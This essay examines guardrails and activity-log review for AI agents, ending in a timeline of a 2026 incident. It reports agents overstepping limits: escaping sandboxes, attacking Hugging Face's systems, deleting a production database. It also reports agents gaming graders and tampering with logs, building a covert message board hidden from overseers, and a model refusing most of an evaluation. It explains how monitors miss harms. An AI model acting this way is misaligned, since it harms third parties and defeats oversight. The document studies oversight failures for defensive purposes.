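# Can an AI agent's activity logs reveal a problem before anyone asks? Guardrails set in advance and the review of logged runs

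## Guardrails, activity logs and who reads them

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that can plan and act in complex environments, with limited human input, to achieve goals. The model runs within a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a link to a database) and the code that connects them. The agent works in a loop. In each turn, the model writes some text and usually a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. A job can take anywhere from a handful of turns to thousands.

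Organisations try to control AI agents partly through design-time guardrails, which are limits set before a run starts, such as permissions, filters, closed computing environments and rules that a person must approve certain actions. The rest is operational oversight, which means watching what agents do and acting on it. Post-deployment review is the part of oversight that examines the records of agents already in use, mainly activity logs, which are the stored records of runs. Oversight seems to lag behind adoption. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature system for governing them.

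### One run through a customer database

Suppose a furniture shop keeps 40,000 customer records and tells an agent to merge the duplicates. It sets four guardrails. The agent's password allows it to change and delete rows in the customer table and nothing else. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, can reach the database server but not the internet. A filter blocks any command that would remove a whole table. An approval rule stops the agent and requests human approval whenever a single command would delete more than 50 rows.

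The agent finds 1,200 pairs of records that share a name and an address. One pair belongs to a mother and daughter who are both named Anna Keller. The model writes that the birth dates differ, that one is probably a typing error, and that the newer record should stay. The agent then deletes the mother's record, along with her open warranty claim.

Every guardrail permits this. The password authorizes the deletion, no traffic leaves the sandbox, the table survives, and the command removes one row. At the end the agent reports 1,200 duplicates merged, and the job looks well done to anyone who reads only that report. The shop had written its limits in terms it could specify in advance, such as tables, rows and network addresses. None of those limits covered the factual question of whether two records describe one woman or two. A rule strict enough to stop this deletion would also have stopped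 all the correct ones.

A real deletion in April 2026 went differently. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a coding agent at work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent met a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token intended for a limited function that in practice carried broad permissions at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. One call erased the live database and the backups on the same volume. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* lists the missing limits: the token, created for managing website domains, had full powers, Railway asked for no confirmation, and nobody had set up a manual approval step for irreversible commands. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that Railway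 now holds such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. (ITPro also reports that Railway recovered the data, where Techzine had described the recovery as incomplete.)

Better guardrails would very probably have saved PocketOS, and nobody there needed a log to notice that something was wrong. The Keller deletion is harder to find because everything keeps working afterwards. Until Mrs Keller calls, the shop can learn of it only from its records.

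### What the records hold and what they leave out

Definitions of an activity log differ on how complete it should be. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the filters and other code around the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) refers to certain inputs and outputs, and allows logs to cover only actions above some level of significance. A smaller log costs less to store and is better for privacy, but a significance threshold would drop entries such as a one-row deletion.

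The transcript is the part of the log most worth reading. It contains the task instruction, the model's reasoning and commentary, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In the Keller run, only the transcript includes the remark about the birth dates. Kirgis and colleagues single out the reasoning because it often shows intent before any action does. Transcripts are long, though, and vary in how much reasoning and commentary they contain. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an October 2025 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times each. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. One model wrote no commentary in more than three quarters of its messages. Two others wrote very little reasoning even though the researchers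 had set reasoning to "high".

Even a full chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, is imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly warns in its September 2026 assessment of four security incidents that models do not always state everything that affects their actions. The remark about a typing error might therefore never have appeared, and the transcript would then show two different birth dates in a tool's output, followed directly by a deletion.

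A tool-call log is narrower, listing each command with its arguments, its result and usually its time. In the log of the Keller run, the deletion appears as one line with a success code, among some 1,200 lines that look the same. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logging and log analysis and found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timing, but less consistently include the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that governed it. An investigator with only the tool-call log could tell that the agent deleted Mrs Keller's record, but not why it did so or whether the shop had allowed it.

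The company that runs the agent and the company that supplies a tool may each keep such a log, and *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that the two are useful for different things. The agent's operator can see how the tool affected the whole run, while the supplier can better see what happened to the tool itself. At the shop, the database's own log would also include deletions by staff and other programs, and the agent's deletions might be hard to pick out if they all used one password.

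Network logs come from the machines around the agent and are separate from its activity log. They record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data moved. They would show nothing wrong in the Keller run, because all the traffic went to the one server the agent was supposed to use. They are far more useful when an agent connects to something it should not. In June 2026 a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines, inside its research environment, and responders linked it to one of the company's own agent evaluations. According to Wang and colleagues, recording at the boundary catches activity that the agent's own software misses, but the entries include less of the agent's context, so someone has to work out which agent made a connection and for what task.

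That leaves the guardrail event log, which records each time a filter blocked a command or an approval rule required human review. Here it is empty, as it would be if all 1,200 merges had been correct. An operator can learn from this log that an agent ran into a limit, and repeated blocks may be a good reason to open the transcript. The log won't reveal a harmful step that stays within the limits.

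Any of these records may also be gone by the time someone wants it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Unless the shop kept its own copy, the transcript could be gone before a complaint arrived in the sixth week.

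### Three times to read a log

A live monitor checks actions as they happen and can block them or raise an alert. For example, in the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. This saves effort, but a monitor designed this way would miss the Keller deletion, which needed no elevated permission.

An offline monitor routinely reads logs after the event, so it cannot stop an action. At the shop, a second model might go through each day's transcripts overnight and flag doubtful merges for a member of staff, who could restore Mrs Keller's record from a backup in the morning. How much such a monitor finds depends first on coverage, the share of an organisation's runs that it examines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, says that the company had widened its offline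 monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. That statement covers Anthropic's own staff and systems, not the shop's.

The remaining option is a retrospective scan, a one-off search of stored logs for a problem that someone now suspects. For example, Mrs Keller rings, a clerk finds her record missing, and the shop searches every merge for pairs of records with different birth dates. Such searches can be very large. Anthropic's 2026 scans covered about 141,000 transcripts at first and about 481 million later. A scan can show how far a problem spread and find cases that nobody had reported, but the damage may be weeks old by then.

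Here, finding a problem "before anyone asks", or unprompted detection, means that an operator finds it from its own records before a complaint, an outside report or a similar incident elsewhere makes it look. The overnight monitor's flag would count, but the search after Mrs Keller's call would not, however many further victims it found, because she supplied the reason to search. An alert from the operator's own network log, such as a firewall alert, also counts, but it is not evidence that anyone could have found the problem by reading the agent's activity log.

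### From record to response

A log entry helps nobody until it leads to a decision. Five things have to happen:

1. The system records the harmful step.
2. A person or a monitor reads that part of the record.
3. The reader recognises a problem.
4. The finding reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent or repair the damage.
5. That person acts.

Review of the Keller case could fail at any of these steps. The shop might log only large deletions, or log everything but have its monitor read one run in twenty. The monitor might read the right transcript and accept the model's explanation about a typing error. In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning in one of its incident transcripts persuaded new offline monitors that no real harm was taking place. Or the monitor might raise a flag in a queue that nobody with access to the backups opens. If a manager does open it, they might decide that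 one doubtful merge is no reason to interrupt useful work. After OpenAI's responders had linked the port sweep of June 2026 to a running evaluation, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would work about six times in ten. It also matters which step fails, because storing more logs does not help an organisation if nobody responds to its alerts.

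The AISI study shows how much can depend on the second step alone. Its score table gave the share of exercises that each model solved. When the researchers read one model's longest transcripts, they found that 95% of its messages there were some version of a refusal to help, and that the model had not engaged with the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts. This evidence was in the logs from the start but was not visible in the scores. The refusals were easy to recognize because they were so repetitive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a search for rare events, such as a coding agent deleting a database, should mainly avoid missing any, because a person can check a few suspected cases by hand. The furniture shop's problem is harder because it asked for deletions, and the wrong one is among more than a thousand correct ones.

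### Test runs and customer use

Many of the best-documented cases of agents going wrong come from training and evaluation, when a developer teaches a model or measures what it can do. These runs differ from customer use in ways that affect how often agents misbehave.

Developers often switch safeguards off when they evaluate models. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report concerns agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters it applies to customer use, in order to measure the models' full ability. The evaluation also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions) and auto-review of OpenAI's products. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards of its released models.

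The tasks in an evaluation may also be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and it considers these a significant factor in the agents' probing of their sandbox. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning text than OpenAI's products offer, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could drop to less than 1% of its earlier level when it ran with the Codex product's software and system prompt. This is a company's early test of its own product, but the direction is plausible, and it would be wrong to use the frequency of misbehaviour in such evaluations to predict how often an agent will misbehave in a furniture shop.

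A developer can keep and search every transcript from its own evaluations. Customers' logs are harder to review because they contain personal data, and some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents, which draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, generally lack activity logs. Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion rely largely on the founder's post, Railway's statement and an explanation the agent wrote after the founder questioned it.

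## The case for preventing failures and the case for reading records

Suppose the furniture shop opens its guardrail event log after a month and finds it empty. The agent may have done nothing wrong. But the log would also be empty if the agent had made a dozen mistakes like the Keller deletion, because no guardrail covers them, or if someone had switched off the approval rule in the first week to get a large import through and then forgotten about it.

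This kind of forgetting is apparently common. Winn Schwartau writes in Cyber Defense Magazine that administrators often turn security controls off during audits and maintenance and forget to turn them back on. One of the problems in Anthropic's records is a safeguard on a contractor platform that was off for months.

The shop can easily check for this by sending a command that ought to trigger the rule, such as one that deletes 51 rows from a dummy table, and seeing whether the agent stops. Schwartau warns that a test of a network's protection is only good for the moment of the test, so the shop would have to repeat it. Such tests can also only catch faults that someone has thought of in advance. To find out whether the agent is merging the wrong customers, someone has to look at the merges.

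The value of an empty log also depends on how the shop wrote its rules. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that designers list what a program may do and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". The shop's password follows this advice, since it permits changes to one table and nothing more, but the filter against removing whole tables is a prohibition. If the filter misses one way of writing the removal command, the shop will find out when an agent writes it that way.

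### The argument for prevention

A log entry records something that has already happened. If an agent has published a password, sent money abroad or erased the only copy of a file, reading the log won't undo it. At PocketOS, a single call did the damage, so even a perfect review of the agent's log would have come too late.

Isolation avoids this problem by putting the harmful action out of reach. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a separation into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. In their design, a hardware register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. The hardware checks every memory reference against that range. The program can't widen the range, because only a supervisor program can load new numbers into the register. Nobody outside needs to monitor what the program does within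 its range. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a sandbox that contains a copy of the data, with no network connection and no passwords that work anywhere else. If the agent ruined the copy, the shop could make another.

Tight limits are useful even where full isolation is impractical, partly because they leave less to read. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the privileges its job requires. They point out that this leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. If only one of a company's 40 agents can delete customer records, an investigator looking into a missing record has only that agent's logs to read.

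Logs can also give a company a false sense of control, because storing a record of everything its agents do doesn't by itself affect what they do next. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes logging, the recording of information, from auditing, its analysis. An organisation can log extensively for years while auditing very little, and the money might have been better spent on finding access tokens with too many permissions.

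Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether records could replace prevention, an approach they called "compromise recording". Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will know. This is good enough if the papers contain a tactical plan, because a commander who knows the enemy has it can draw up another. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the break-in. A break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any changes and erase the internal record of them. This is a serious objection to relying on an agent's activity log if the agent can edit it, so an operator should store the log somewhere the agent can't write.

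But the same paper also gives reasons not to rely on prevention alone. It calls security a negative requirement because the aim is that no unauthorised use ever happens. To prove that, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. The paper reports that attempts to break into many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded. It warns that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole". The OpenAI agents that got out of a closed evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems are a recent reason to take this warning seriously.

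Isolation also gets in the way of useful work. Schwartau accepts that an air gap, meaning no connection at all, is perfect security, but says it defeats the purpose of having a network. The furniture shop would have a similar problem if it gave its agent a copy of the customer table, because merging 1,200 duplicates in the copy is only useful once someone transfers the changes to the real table. Transferring them unread would still delete Mrs Keller's record, but a day later. To prevent that, the shop would have to review the agent's work first, which isolation was supposed to make unnecessary. The copy does give the shop time for that review.

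### How quickly someone has to respond

Schwartau's account of security is about time. He calls a system secure when

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long it takes to detect an attack, and R is how long it takes to respond. His example is a jewellery shop whose window offers no real protection, so that P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police need about two minutes, which leaves the thieves 121 seconds. For a company network, he supposes that detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and the repair takes two. An intruder then has nine minutes and ten seconds of free access. The figures are illustrations, and he suggests that the real ones are often worse.

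For an agent, the most useful definition of P is the time between the harmful action and the point at which nobody can repair the damage. At PocketOS this was close to zero. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, which makes even a nightly review useful. A deletion that just misses one review waits about 24 hours for the next. If the review takes six hours and a member of staff needs three more to cancel the deletion, the total is 33 hours, well within the hold. At a weekend it might take longer than 48 hours. Schwartau says that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the same as the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

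Railway's hold is itself a design-time guardrail, and it works without checking whether a deletion is correct. This kind of guardrail seems the best answer to the dispute between preventing failures and reading records. It delays an action or keeps it reversible, so it can cover mistakes that nobody predicted, provided that someone reads the records before the delay runs out.

In the Keller case, P is how long the shop keeps its backups. If it keeps them for 30 days, an overnight or weekly check would save the record, but a complaint in the sixth week would come too late.

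Reading the records can still be worthwhile after that point, because the formula covers one harm at a time and agents repeat their mistakes. The shop may have lost Mrs Keller's warranty claim for good, but it can stop the agent from merging the customer records of another mother and daughter next month.

The formula also assumes that failures are detected. If nobody reads a run, or a monitor reads it and finds nothing wrong, D lasts until a customer complains. Early detection therefore depends largely on whether a reader can pick out a few bad runs from a very large number of good ones. Computer security specialists had worked on that problem for decades before there were AI agents to monitor.

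### Audit trails before AI agents

An audit trail is a record of who did what on a computer system. An American guide for secure systems, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, gives its purpose as detecting and deterring break-ins and revealing misuse. (Deterrence presumably works better on a clerk with a job to lose than on a software agent.)

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes how one customer used its audit trails. The customer's computers produced accounting records every day, and staff turned these into audit trails weekly or monthly. Most of the trails went to data-processing personnel, and few went to the people responsible for the data. Anyone working with the records was "overwhelmed with data", much of it useless for security because it was designed for billing.

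The company still considered audit essential, because access controls can't stop people from misusing access that they legitimately have. It argued that as controls improved, the audit trail would be virtually the only way to detect actions that were "authorized but excessive". For example, an employee who is allowed to look up any customer breaks no access rule by copying all the customer records one evening. The Keller deletion broke no access rule either. But the company also conceded that small misuses of legitimate access, such as a user extracting two extra records, would escape detection under any circumstances, and one wrong deletion among 1,200 is even smaller than that.

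That limit followed from what the company could measure, mostly the time of day, the length of a session, and the amount of data read and written. These measurements can't distinguish Anna Keller's record from a real duplicate. A language model reading the transcript can at least compare the two birth dates, which is the main reason to expect more from log review now than in 1980.

The company's design was otherwise close to a modern offline monitor. Once a day, a program would compare each session with the same user's earlier sessions and report any that fell more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. A security officer could then call up a detailed, chronological record of that user's actions. The company expected nearly all of the reported sessions to be harmless, and recommended further investigation mainly when the unusual behavior recurred. If a measure follows a bell curve,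 about one ordinary session in a hundred would be reported. A security office monitoring 50 to 100 people, as the company envisioned, could manage that.

Automated detection developed from this beginning. Axelsson's 2000 survey of the field cites the Anderson study, Denning's 1987 work and a few others as the early research that identified two main strategies. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a computer and flags departures from it. Signature detection looks for patterns that someone has described in advance, so, like a guardrail, it depends on someone foreseeing the fault. Anomaly detection can in principle find abuses of legitimate access that no policy describes, but an attacker can gradually accustom it to bad behaviour. The same can happen without an attacker. If an agent has merged relatives since its first day, the detector will treat those merges as normal.

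*Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails* (Wetmore, 1993) reports that the developers of these tools assumed a security officer would also inspect the logs carefully, but most administrators relied entirely on the tool's conclusions. Their reliance was understandable given the volume of records, but it left nobody to catch the tool's mistakes.

### A million runs a day

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* uses simple probability to show that the false alarm is the most important of those mistakes. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the bad events are. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, about a million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day that each affect about ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, of which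 two are bad. If the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless event in a thousand, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000, even if the detector never misses an intrusion.

The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose that a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day and that 10 of them go badly wrong. A monitor reads every run, catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and a monitor this accurate would be a good one. It produces 9 true alerts (90% of 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990). The share of alerts that are real is therefore

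9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, 1,009 alerts take about 168 hours. The company would need 21 people reading for eight hours each, every day of the week, to find nine of the ten bad runs.

Kirgis and colleagues advise accepting false alarms when searching for rare events. This is sensible for a few thousand evaluation transcripts, but here there are a thousand suspected cases every day.

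A second stage of screening can reduce the number of false alerts that people have to review. A slower, more careful monitor rereads only the runs that the first one flagged, and people see only the runs that it flags again. The second monitor reads about one run in a thousand, so it can cost nearly a thousand times as much per run before it doubles the monitoring bill. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses either 95% or 99% of the false ones. The table compares this with two ways of improving the first monitor.

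| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of human reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| First monitor catches every bad run | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 |
| First monitor's false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18 |
| Second monitor dismisses 95% of false alerts | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 10 |
| Second monitor dismisses 99% of false alerts | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 3 |

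The workload depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms, so catching every bad run would barely change it. With the better of the two second monitors, one person could do the reading in a morning. However, the two stages together miss about two bad runs a day, compared with one for the first monitor alone.

The calculation depends on the second monitor judging the alerts accurately, but the false alerts are runs that the first monitor has already misjudged. Both may well flag a legitimate backup that looks like data theft, particularly if they use the same underlying model. If the second monitor dismisses only half of the false alerts, people are left with about 85 hours of reading a day, and fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. A company should therefore test its second monitor on flagged runs, because good results on ordinary runs could be badly misleading.

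People may stop checking alerts even under the conditions in the last row of the table. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarms altogether, even on days with enough time to check every one.

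A small business has few alerts to check, but its staff can still lose trust in the monitor. If the furniture shop's agents complete 200 runs a day and the same monitor checks them, the shop gets one false alarm about every five days. At the same failure rate, a run goes badly wrong about once in 500 days, and by then the clerk has looked into roughly a hundred alerts and found nothing.

Misbehaviour can be much more frequent in training and evaluation runs. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the first monitor alone gives 900 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones per million runs, so nearly half of its alerts are real. The same monitor could therefore look excellent in a developer's tests and nearly useless in customer use, even if its accuracy is the same in both.

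An operator also cannot judge a monitor by how many alerts it produces. A monitor that missed all ten bad runs would still produce about 1,000 alerts a day. One that caught nine of them would produce about nine more, a difference too small to notice amid ordinary daily variation. A better test is to plant runs with known faults among the real ones and count how many the monitor flags, though this only measures how well it finds the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

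## OpenAI's agents in 2026: signals that were seen and not acted on

An accurate alert can reach a person the same day and still change nothing. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed the company's agents going beyond their limits three times before some of those agents broke into Hugging Face. The runs either continued or resumed within days. OpenAI later published a dated list of events, and outside researchers examined more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, so readers can trace each signal to the point where the response stopped. The incidents all occurred in training and evaluation runs, not in customer use.

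### From the first note to the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, many without direct internet access. To install software they used Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Many agents shared one login, so they could see files that others had left there. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May some agents had also used Artifactory to get onto the internet.

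The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The last column is inferred from OpenAI's account, using the five steps from record to response: recording, reading, recognising, passing on and acting.

| Date | Signal | Decision | Days from 11 July | Step that seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observes the message board and forbidden internet access | None reported | 46 before | Passing on |
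| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, which responders trace to an evaluation | Let the evaluation run on | 14 before | Acting |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory | Rebuild Artifactory and resume evaluations on 7 July | 6 before | Recognising |
| 8–13 July | Transcripts and messages record the attack as it develops | None reported | 3 before to 2 after | Reading |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 5 after | Reading |
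| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual account activity | Stop the active runs | 8 after | None |

OpenAI doesn't say which team saw the message board in May or what that team did next. The information can't have spread widely, because about six weeks later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board.

OpenAI was training models during this delay, and the research model behind the July attack learned in an environment where the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. In some training tasks, the model received a reward after using tools it was never meant to have, which makes a model more likely to use them again. If someone had closed the board in May, the agents in July might have been less likely to build another.

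The port-sweep alert came 32 days after the team's observation. This time the responders identified the evaluation, which OpenAI calls ExploitGym, and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. The sweep was inside OpenAI's research environment, where the agents had no legitimate reason to look for other machines. They had gained administrator powers over Artifactory the day before, but the responders apparently didn't discover this until 5 July. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to break into software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise, and the staff may have been dealing with many harmless alerts.

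They discovered it then because the agents had overloaded Artifactory and taken it out of service. The alert got a much stronger response, perhaps because a broken package store disrupts everyone's work. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. The next day it informed JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI dealt with the vulnerable server quickly, but the agents had broken into it while trying to complete their tasks, and replacing the server would not change those tasks or the agents' habits.

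The replacement server came online early on 6 July. Less than 12 hours later it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, a sign that agents were still trying to get out. OpenAI includes these attempts in its list of events but doesn't mention anyone noticing them at the time. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

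Over the next five days the main problem was coverage. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly those of its internal coding agents, and much less those of agents in research runs. (It claims that the monitoring it has since added would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.)

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose, according to The Record. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI doesn't report having searched its agents' transcripts at that point. A search would have been sensible, because it was testing the hacking ability of a very large number of agents, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

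The alert that exposed the agents arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 54 days after the internal team's observation. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. All five steps had worked within about five and a half hours, which would be fast for most organizations, but during that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In Schwartau's terms, detection and response together took longer than the protection lasted.

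OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents may eventually show what OpenAI did with the May observation.

### Who found out first

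In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI learned its agent had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI called this account inaccurate but did not specify what was wrong with it.

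The dates OpenAI later published fit most of the Reuters version. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and said in its 16 July disclosure that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI dates the first evidence of its involvement to 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face at roughly ten days.

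OpenAI's claim of an internal discovery is also true, but its staff had discovered only that agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Nothing connected the 19 July alert to Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found they were stolen. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also concludes from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI learned of its role through this exchange.

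The discovery of the internal break-in can fairly be called unprompted, though it came from a security alert and not from anyone reading an activity log. But Hugging Face found the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, and OpenAI needed its help to recognise it. Hugging Face's records showed what had happened to its servers but not who was responsible. OpenAI had transcripts that identified the agents and contained their reasons, but apparently nobody had read them.

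### What the transcripts contained

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. During the busiest period, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined in.

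The agents' reasoning was explicit. One transcript contains the line "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and in others agents acknowledge that the attack was unethical and outside the assigned task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it.

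Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. They continued because they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They put enormous effort into fooling this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how it worked. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts.

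Reviewing even a small sample of transcripts might have exposed the agents that used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If the number was 30,000, about 4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of theirs. But only 76 agents had posted six hours after the first message, so a sample taken then could easily have missed them all.

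Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so a person couldn't have read the sample in time. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI models, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators spent about $400,000 on model time in six days, or roughly $300 for each transcript they had. A monitor that only had to detect an unauthorised message board would presumably cost far less.

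The attack faded partly because a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators couldn't explain why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. OpenAI's list of events contains no decision to stop them, and its responders didn't begin shutting down the evaluation until a week later.

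The investigation is much less informative about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. That left out the message board's first weeks in May and the break-in that triggered the alert of 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The account of who saw each signal and what they decided therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

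Within those limits, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues substantial access, which grew. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned whether the data was complete, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The larger dataset led them to make significant revisions. Until the third visit, for example, they had thought the name of one of the most important organising agents referred to a phase of a project.

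The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. They say that, apart from the removals they marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although the model time was free. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

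Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave a time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times before they could put events in order. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts to tamper with logs that it observed affected those its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious alterations in about 7% of their transcripts and couldn't rule out subtler ones.

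### Cases from before July

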